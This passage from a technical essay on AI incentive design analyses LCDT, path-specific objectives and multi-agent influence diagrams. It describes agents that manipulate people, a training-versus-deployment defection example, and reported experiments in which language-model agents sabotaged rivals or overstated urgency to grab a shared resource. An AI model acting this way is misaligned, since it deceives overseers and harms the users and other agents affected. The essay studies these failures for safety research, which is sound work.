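A more detailed model can also hide an agent. Suppose the robot at the door models the person as nerves and muscles. The sound of a request sets off signals in the nerves, the arm moves, and the door opens 90% of the time. None of these nodes is a decision, so the robot deletes nothing and can once more ask the person to open the door. The same model also lets it manipulate the person by finding sounds that make them do things they would never have agreed to.

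Shimi and Hubinger hope that a learned model will form the concept of an agent on its own, as language models may have to do to reproduce text about people. They also suggest teaching the system to copy how humans attribute beliefs and desires, since humans tend to see agents where there are none. Mistaking objects for agents is safer than the reverse but makes the system less useful. For example, a robot that labels a thermostat as an agent will not adjust it, because the robot is built to assume that its actions cannot affect agents.

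Armstrong met this difficulty with subagents when he asked how a penalty could distinguish a second robot from a rolling boulder. LCDT needs the same distinction for everything in the world. Holtman thinks that labelling agents imperfectly would still suppress some manipulation, which seems right for the people who are labelled. But if the system can choose among several descriptions of the world, it may settle on those that label fewer things as agents, because they leave it more ways to raise its score.

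### A goalkeeper who has learned the agent's habits

Other agents may also have learned from what the agent did in the past. Holtman's example is a football-playing robot close to the goal, where the keeper must choose a side before seeing the shot. The robot is better at shooting to the left. With some invented figures, its chances of scoring might be:

| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
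|---|---|---|
| Robot shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| Robot shoots right | 90% | 20% |

Holtman first argued that a sensible prior would have the robot shooting left most of the time. The keeper in the robot's model would then usually go left, so the robot would shoot right. He considered this a form of deception that LCDT should prevent. Shimi objected that when the robot and keeper choose only once, at the same time, no arrow runs from the shot to the keeper's decision. The robot therefore has no arrow to cut, doesn't use the prior, and follows ordinary causal decision theory. Holtman accepted this and corrected his comment. The prior matters only in a game with several shots, where the keeper learns from the earlier ones.

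Suppose the keeper has seen many left-hand shots and now goes left 80% of the time. Shooting left scores 58% of the time and shooting right 76%, so the robot shoots right. An LCDT robot wouldn't have spent a month shooting left to prepare this surprise, since it ignores how each shot affects what the keeper does later. But it exploits the keeper's habit once the habit exists, which is a returning effect. It also fails to foresee that the keeper will learn from the surprise.

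Holtman's proposed repair calculates the keeper's expectations as if the robot shot at random. If the modeled keeper then goes left and right equally often, shooting left scores 70% of the time and shooting right 55%, so the robot predictably shoots left every time. A keeper who knows about the repair can always go left, which cuts the robot's success rate to 50%. The best mixture of shots would have scored about 65% of the time against any keeper.

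Shimi doubted that exploiting the habit counts as deception, because the shot openly shows what the robot wants. Holtman associated the word with plans that first give someone a false belief and then use it. LCDT does remove the incentive to deceive in this narrower sense, at least towards agents it has labelled, because creating the false belief helps only by changing the other agent's later decision.

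### The burnt kite

The most serious objection is that almost any action changes what other people can do. Joe Collman, commenting on the post, imagines an LCDT agent beside a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, but if the agent burns the kite, the person can only gesture angrily.

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 10% chance that it burns the kite. The agent must then assume a 90% chance that the person has a kite to fly, whatever the agent does. If it considers burning the kite, it can keep its model consistent by assuming that the fire will fail. Or it can assume that the kite will burn and that the person will still have a 90% chance of being able to fly it. Collman argues that for any action with real consequences, the agent must likewise believe either that it affects nothing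 or that it lives in an inconsistent world.

Holtman replied that the inconsistency wouldn't stop the calculation. In the edited graph, the person goes through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there, and the model still produces a score. But the score may be poor, and an agent that acts on poor scores may be useless or dangerous. In simulations of Holtman's own input-terminal agent, the people in the planning model sometimes attacked the agent because their terminal no longer worked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* reports that this also had complex effects on the agent's behaviour outside the model. Holtman considers those planning models more coherent than LCDT's, because they change only the software the agent runs and leave the rest of the world intact.

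The kite is a recanting witness, like the pneumonia in the AZT example. The agent must treat the kite as burnt when counting the fire's direct effects, but as probably intact when predicting the person's choice. A path-specific objective creates the same inconsistency around the delicate state. Designers can keep that state small, whereas LCDT creates an inconsistency around every decision that anyone makes.

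The result can also depend on how someone draws the graph, even when the alternatives describe the same facts before the cut. In Collman's example, an agent could delete itself to free up disk space. If an arrow runs directly from the deletion to the free space, deletion looks worthwhile, because the agent assumes that its later self will do the same work regardless. If the path runs through the later self's use of memory, and the graph treats that use as part of an agent, deletion appears to free nothing.

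Collman tentatively proposed adding a node for what other agents will be able to do, labelling that node as an agent, and routing all of an action's effects through it. This removes the inconsistency, but the acting agent then expects its fire to leave the kite unharmed, and most of its other actions would seem equally futile.

### Simulating agents instead of acting among them

Hubinger accepted the inconsistency and argued that it does little harm if designers use LCDT only to simulate other agents. His main example is HCH, an idealised adviser made of a simulated person who can consult other simulated people, who can consult others in turn. An LCDT agent that imitates HCH gets utility only from how closely its output matches what HCH would say. The path from its decision to that utility doesn't pass through any other agent's decision, so it needs no cooperation from others. It also has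 no reason to delete itself, because HCH wouldn't do that.

Hubinger claimed that an LCDT agent will behave as badly in training as it would in use, so developers can see and correct its faults. He didn't claim that LCDT makes an agent good. Such an agent may destroy things that people depend on for a tiny gain elsewhere, since it ignores how this affects their choices.

Shimi and Hubinger illustrate this with an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or deployed. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, while cooperating lets the agent continue. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating at the last step earns nothing. With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability q has an expected reward of q + 4q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 5/8. The best policy therefore includes some cooperation, only to get through training. (Shimi and Hubinger give 1/3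 instead of 5/8, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An LCDT agent assumes that its action can't affect the overseer who judges it in training. It therefore considers only the deployment step and always defects, which exposes the problem at once.

Collman questioned whether simulation avoids the problem of labels. An accurate simulation of a person behaves like a person, so any test that labels people as agents should label the simulation too. The LCDT agent would then assume that it couldn't affect that part of its own calculation and would adjust the rest badly. If the test doesn't label the simulation as an agent because it consists of small parts that aren't agents, it shouldn't label real people as agents either, for the same reason.

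Hubinger called this a real concern. He suggested that the agent might simulate people using processes that aren't themselves agents, which would probably be safer. But he conceded that doing this efficiently might be impossible. Otherwise the agent would need to know when not to label its own internal calculations. This weakens the reply to the kite objection, because simulation was supposed to be the case where the cut does no harm.

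Holtman saw a wider range of uses. If a sensor supplies the reward and people are only bystanders, an LCDT agent might do its job well and have less incentive to deceive or control them. But the agent completely ignores any reward that a person supplies directly, which limits LCDT a good deal because many current systems learn from human ratings.

### Forecasts that people act on

Later work has mostly considered LCDT as a remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a model that predicts a fall in a share price, which leads its users to sell and so makes the price fall. A model that aims at accuracy may therefore favour forecasts that make themselves come true. The paper lists LCDT as one way to make a model ignore the effects of its forecasts on other agents. But it says that controlling which decision theory a model learns is extremely difficult,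 and doubts whether decision theory is the right way to describe a predictive model at all.

The paper also considers asking the model about a world in which nobody reads its forecast. This fails if other AI systems in that world predict what the forecast would have been and act on it. The paper concludes that developers should ask about worlds without any powerful AI. An LCDT model could in principle cut the paths through those systems, but only if it labelled all of them as agents.

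In April 2026, Arun's *Recursive forecasting* proposed getting long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about near-term reward by having it repeatedly predict its own next forecast. Arun warns of a scenario in which several AI companies ask such a model whether their rivals will stay cautious. The model forecasts a race, each company decides that waiting is too risky, and the race begins. Arun mentions LCDT models as a possible fix but says they have their own problems and would need some modification for this purpose. Neither *Recursive forecasting* nor the 2023 paper trains a model to use LCDT.

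Suppose the companies race with a probability of 90% if the forecast is "race" and 30% if it is "caution", and the model earns 1 for a correct forecast. An ordinary model expects 0.9 for "race" and 0.7 for "caution", so it forecasts a race. An LCDT model with an even prior averages the two probabilities and assumes a 60% chance of a race whatever it forecasts. It expects 0.6 for "race" and 0.4 for "caution", so it also forecasts a race, with the same effect on the companies.

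With an even prior, both models forecast a race exactly when the probabilities of racing after each of the two forecasts add up to more than 1. If the prior gives "caution" a chance of 80%, the LCDT model assumes a 42% chance of a race and forecasts caution, and the companies then race only 30% of the time. The cut removes the model's incentive to steer the companies, but whoever chooses the prior may still determine which way its forecast pushes them.

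## Groups in which only some agents are restricted

A restriction on an agent's objective applies only to agents whose designers adopt it. A recommender usually shares its readers with other companies' systems, which may benefit from changing a reader's taste. Unlike a subagent that the recommender builds on purpose, such a system already exists and has its own reward. It can also adapt to the restricted recommender's behaviour.

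### Diagrams with several decision-makers

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to groups. In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision and utility belongs to one agent. A decision rule gives the probability of each choice, given whatever the agent knows when it chooses. A full set of decision rules is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own rules.

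In Koller and Milch's main example, Alice is planning a patio and considers poisoning a tree in Bob's yard that blocks her view of the ocean. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. To work out whether the poison is worthwhile, Alice needs to know what Bob does when the tree looks sick, so her decision strategically relies on his. Bob's decision doesn't rely on hers, because he sees the tree's condition and the poison affects its survival only through that condition. Koller and Milch prove a graphical test for this kind of reliance. Like the test for control incentives, it shows only whether a graph allows it.

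If we fix Bob's decision rule, as an imputed policy fixes an agent's own later decisions, Alice faces a single-agent problem and the test for control incentives applies again. But the test's result may be wrong if Bob would change his rule in response to a change in Alice's.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents this possibility by adding a node for each decision rule, with arrows into it from whatever the agent considers when choosing the rule. This distinguishes a change that agents learn about before choosing their rules from one that comes too late for them to adapt.

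In their job-market example, a job is worth 5 to a worker. A degree costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2, and the two types are equally common. The only input to the employer's hiring system is whether the worker has a degree. In one equilibrium, everyone gets a degree and the system rejects anyone without one. Now suppose a lottery gives degrees to half the workers. If the system keeps its old rule, workers' average payoff is 1.75, because half of them get a job after an average degree cost of 1.5 and the rest get nothing. If the employer hears about the lottery first, a degree is no longer evidence of the worker's type. The system then offers everyone a job, and the average payoff rises to 4.25.

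In Hammond and colleagues' simplified model, the same method predicts that a proposed British ban on charging existing home-insurance customers more than new ones would raise prices for both groups. Before the ban, two firms each charge new customers £206 and existing customers £244. Once they adapt to it, one charges everyone £250 and the other £288. The more expensive firm keeps its customers because switching costs them £38. A forecast that assumed the firms would not change how they set prices would not predict these increases.

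### A restricted recommender and an unrestricted partner

Suppose recommender A has a path-specific objective, while B, another company's marketing system, has the ordinary objective of maximising its own earnings. As in the single-agent mailing case, A makes three decisions, and plain content earns it 5 each time. At the first step, A can instead pass its user list to B, which earns A 4. If B has the list, it sends a campaign that narrows the reader's taste at the second step, and A can then earn 10 from hooked content at the third. B sends the campaign because selling to that reader afterwards earns it 6, while its usual business earns it 2.

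| What the designers cut from A's score | A passes the list | A keeps the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 5 + 10 = 19 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Only A's direct influence on taste | 4 + 5 + 10 = 19 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Every path to taste, including those through B | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Every path, when B would narrow taste anyway | 4 + 5 + 10 = 19 | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 |

Cutting A's direct influence changes nothing, because A affects the reader's taste only through B. When the designers also cut the paths through B, A keeps its list. Unlike an agent that ignores all its effects on other agents, A can still predict how B will react and count any benefit that doesn't depend on the reader's taste.

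In the last row, B already has a list of its own. A's baseline then includes the narrowed taste, as if it were a natural change. A collects 20, which is more than it could have earned by causing the change itself. It has no incentive to cause the change and no reason to warn the reader.

The full cut doesn't cover a payment from B. The list is worth 4 to B, and passing it lowers A's score by only 1, so any price between 1 and 4 benefits both. At a price of 2, A scores 16 for passing the list and 15 for keeping it. B pays at once, whatever happens to the reader's taste later, so there is no path through taste to cut. But B pays only because it expects the campaign to change that taste. If the campaign stopped working, B would stop paying and A would keep its list. A's behaviour again depends on the value of changing the reader's taste, so the incentive has returned through the price. The designers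 could leave payments from other agents out of A's score, but A would then turn down harmless trades too.

### How the partner adapts to the restriction

Now suppose B can buy a similar list elsewhere for 3, but has to decide before it knows whether A will pass its own. Leaving out payments to A, the actual earnings are:

| | B waits | B buys a list |
|---|---|---|
| A passes its list | A earns 19, B earns 6 | A earns 19, B earns 3 |
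| A keeps its list | A earns 15, B earns 2 | A earns 20, B earns 3 |

Without a restriction, this game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, A passes its list and B waits. In the other, A keeps its list and B buys one. In both equilibria, each agent would lose by changing its choice, so both meet the stricter tests that *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extended to these diagrams.

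Suppose the agents start in the equilibrium where A passes its list, and A's designers then cut every path to the reader's taste. If the designers assume that B will keep waiting, they predict that A will earn 15 and the reader's taste will stay broad. But A now scores 1 more by keeping its list than by passing it, whatever B does. Once B learns this, it buys a list, because buying gives it 3 and waiting gives it 2. The reader's taste narrows as before, and A earns 20 instead of 19.

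The restriction has worked as designed, since A no longer gains by causing the change, but the reader is no better off. To protect her, someone would have to restrict B too, or raise the price of outside lists above 4 so that B would do better with its ordinary business. A's designers may not be able to do either.

### Rewarding the two systems together

If one company owns both systems, it may be tempted to reward each for their combined earnings, so that they cooperate. This gives B a reason to change the reader's taste for A's benefit. Suppose B has a list, but the campaign now brings B only 1, in fees that don't depend on taste. B's scores from the second step onwards are:

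| What B is rewarded for | Sends the campaign | Does ordinary business |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earnings | 1 | 2 |
| Both systems' earnings | 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 | 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 |
| Both systems' earnings, with every path through taste cut | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 | 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 |

B wouldn't send the campaign if it were rewarded only for its own earnings, even if A gave it the list for free. But if B were rewarded for total earnings, it would pay 3 for a list and send the campaign, because its reward would then be 13 instead of 12. In the diagram, joint reward adds an arrow from A's earnings to B's reward, which completes a path from B's campaign to B's reward through the reader's taste. A's own objective doesn't have to change for this to happen.

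If the company compares whole pairs of systems by their total earnings, training can go further and favour a version of A that ignores its restriction. A pair earns 17 if A keeps its list and B does ordinary business, 18 if B buys a list, and 20 if A passes its list.

The company can avoid this by rewarding the systems separately, which loses some useful cooperation, or by giving both the same path-specific objective. The second option also requires a baseline that leaves out both systems' influence. If each system's baseline leaves out only its own actions, each can treat the other's influence as natural and prepare to profit from it.

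### Whether influence through someone else's choice counts

Whether A is responsible for what B does with the list is a different question from whether A gains by it, as a familiar kind of puzzle about harm shows. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost them either way, so a simple comparison of outcomes implies that Alice did him no harm. A path-specific comparison instead supposes that Alice leaves the clubs alone and that Eve does nothing, as in the actual case. Bob then keeps his clubs, so on this comparison Alice's theft harmed him.

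But it isn't always right to leave out the path through Eve. Suppose Bob has $2. Alice steals $1, which puts him on his guard and stops Eve from taking everything. It seems natural to say that Alice harmed him. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him to give him a painless death. Here it seems natural to say that Alice did not harm him, because of what Eve would have done. The two stories have the same causal graph, and in both Alice replaces the worst outcome with the middle one, so we can't tell from the graph alone whether to count the path through Eve.

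In the mailing case, leaving out the paths through B would clear A completely, because A affects the reader's taste in no other way. Designers should therefore leave these paths out when calculating what A gains, but include them when calculating what A has done. If B would otherwise have bought a list, designers also need to separate B's decision to buy from its decision to run the campaign. As with Eve, they can hold the purchase at what it actually was while letting the campaign depend on whether B has a list.

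Hammond and colleagues adapt a measure of blame that makes the difficulty concrete. It takes the increase in the probability of an outcome and discounts it by how much the agent would have lost by acting otherwise:

blame = (increase in probability) × (S − extra cost of the alternative) / S

S is a number that sets how much the cost of avoiding an action reduces the blame for it. Suppose S is 20 and B is waiting for A's list. Passing the list raises the probability of a narrow taste from 0 to 1, and keeping it would have cost A 4, so A's blame is 0.8. If we instead assume that B would respond to A's refusal by buying a list, the probability is 1 either way and A's blame is 0. Once B has A's list, not sending the campaign would also cost B 4, so B's blame is 0.8 as well, and the measure therefore doesn't divide a fixed amount of blame between the two agents.

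### Learning from a partner's interruptions

An early result on groups of learning agents shows that safeguarding each agent separately may not protect the group. The off-switch task showed that a single Q-learning agent has no reason to avoid interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when agents also learn from each other's interruptions.

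In one example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the time it saves outweighs the small penalty for doing so. Nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, so a safeguard against learning from its own interruptions doesn't stop it from learning to influence whether Adam brakes.

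El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions leave every agent able to explore and don't change what an agent learns from a given state and action. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet this standard with Q-learning, but agents that see only their own actions can fail it even in a very simple game, in which two agents earn a reward of 1 if they press the same button. If people keep making one agent press the second button, the other learns that the first button rarely earns a reward, and can't tell that the interruptions are the reason.

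El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signalling to every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and discarding those steps from training. They prove that this restores the property, but it requires a reliable signal shared by the whole group and loses data. The result also covers only what agents learn from each step. An agent that predicts its partner's behaviour when choosing an action could still take the interruptions into account. The proofs are for agents that keep a table of values, and the paper includes no tests on neural networks.

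### Limits on what agents may do

Recent experiments on groups of language-model agents mostly concern permissions or care, and only one of those described here also varies what the agents gain. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) ran pairs of agents in a simulated software-release system. Each agent had its own release to finish. The system also allowed it to act on the other agent's release, but its written assignment did not.

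In some runs, the instructions told an agent that its reward depended only on its own result. In others, it depended on the difference between the two results, so an agent heading for 0 against a rival's 100 could raise its reward from 0 to 50 by making the rival fail. Kanchi also varied whether the list of suggested actions included ones that affected the rival, and whether it stated what they would achieve. The number of runs out of 52 in which an agent interfered with its rival's work was:

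| Reward depends on | Actions against the rival | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with their effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference in results | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Difference in results | Listed with their effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Making the reward depend on the rival's result creates a control incentive over that result. Interference became more common under this reward, but when no effect was stated, the increase was statistically clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No agent interfered when the list left out the relevant actions, even though the tools still worked, so the incentive alone was not enough to cause interference. The experiment tests how models respond to a reward described in their instructions, not what they would learn from being trained on it. It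 also tests competition rather than joint reward, which gives each agent a reason to help its partner, possibly at a reader's expense.

Kanchi then tested whether enforcing the assignments prevents harm, using a simulated queue of security incidents in which both agents could meet their deadlines. The assignments were enforced either by a fixed rule that refused any action on the other agent's incident or by a smaller model that reviewed each request. Both blocked all such interference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of runs in which the other agent missed its deadline fell from 15 out of 40 to 0 with the rule and 1 with the reviewing model. With DeepSeek V3.2, it fell from 14 to 0 with either.

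The one remaining failure came through a permitted action. An agent overstated the urgency of its own incident and took a shared slot that the other agent needed. Enforcing assignments stops one agent from directly affecting the other's work, but it leaves the path through the resource they share, much as cutting A's direct influence on taste leaves the path through B. Enforcement helped a great deal in this experiment because nearly all the harm came through the direct path. It may help less elsewhere, since it leaves the agents' rewards unchanged.

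*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses two gaps in ordinary permissions. An agent may delegate work to another without passing on the limits, or it may combine actions that are harmless separately. In its system, an agent that receives delegated work can use only the resources, actions and kinds of data that both its own role and the delegating agent's permissions allow. Forbidden combinations accumulate along the chain of delegation. Software outside the model keeps a record of earlier actions and checks every new request against it.

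Muruaga proves two properties. First, the set of resources an agent can affect never grows as work passes down the chain, if each agent inherits its predecessor's limits and the budget already spent. Second, no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome, if every such outcome requires at least one pair on the list of forbidden pairs. The system must also check requests one at a time and keep the list fixed during a session. In one test, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

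Across 949 test cases, the system lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when the researcher simulated the approvals. Muruaga states that the system doesn't judge whether an authorised action is the right one.

In the mailing case, the designers could forbid A from combining two actions, passing its list and showing hooked content. Passing the list would then actually earn A only 14, so even an unrestricted A would keep the list. Restricting an agent's permissions can therefore remove an incentive by removing the opportunity to profit. But this works only if the record lasts until the third step, and Muruaga's system starts a new record each session. The rule also doesn't cover the case in which B buys its own list. B isn't working for A, so it doesn't inherit A's limits, and A still collects 20.

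### Care in teams with a shared goal

Agents may also cause harm together when none of them gains by it, because each leaves the problem to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running the same model. In each team, a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

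Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted how it would behave in a team on another.

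Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap across models from 24 points to 4. However, the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled them also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

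Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work. The written requirements did not lead to more testing, so they seem to have helped separately by making the coders more cautious.

All the agents in a team had the same goals, and no condition changed what any of them could gain, so the study is evidence about neglect, not control incentives. It bears on whether a delicate state is stable, because a state that survives one careful agent's side effects may not survive a team in which nobody checks the combined result. In Kanchi's experiments, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere with the other agent in any of 100 runs, and the reasons they gave were mostly about harm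 and fairness, not the limits of their assignment.

Care can protect a reader even where an incentive remains, but the incentive may conflict with that care. Suppose the company that owns both A and B appoints a safety lead who can see both systems and stop B's campaign. If the company also rewards the lead for A's earnings, stopping the campaign reduces the lead's reward by 5, the difference between hooked and plain content at the third step.
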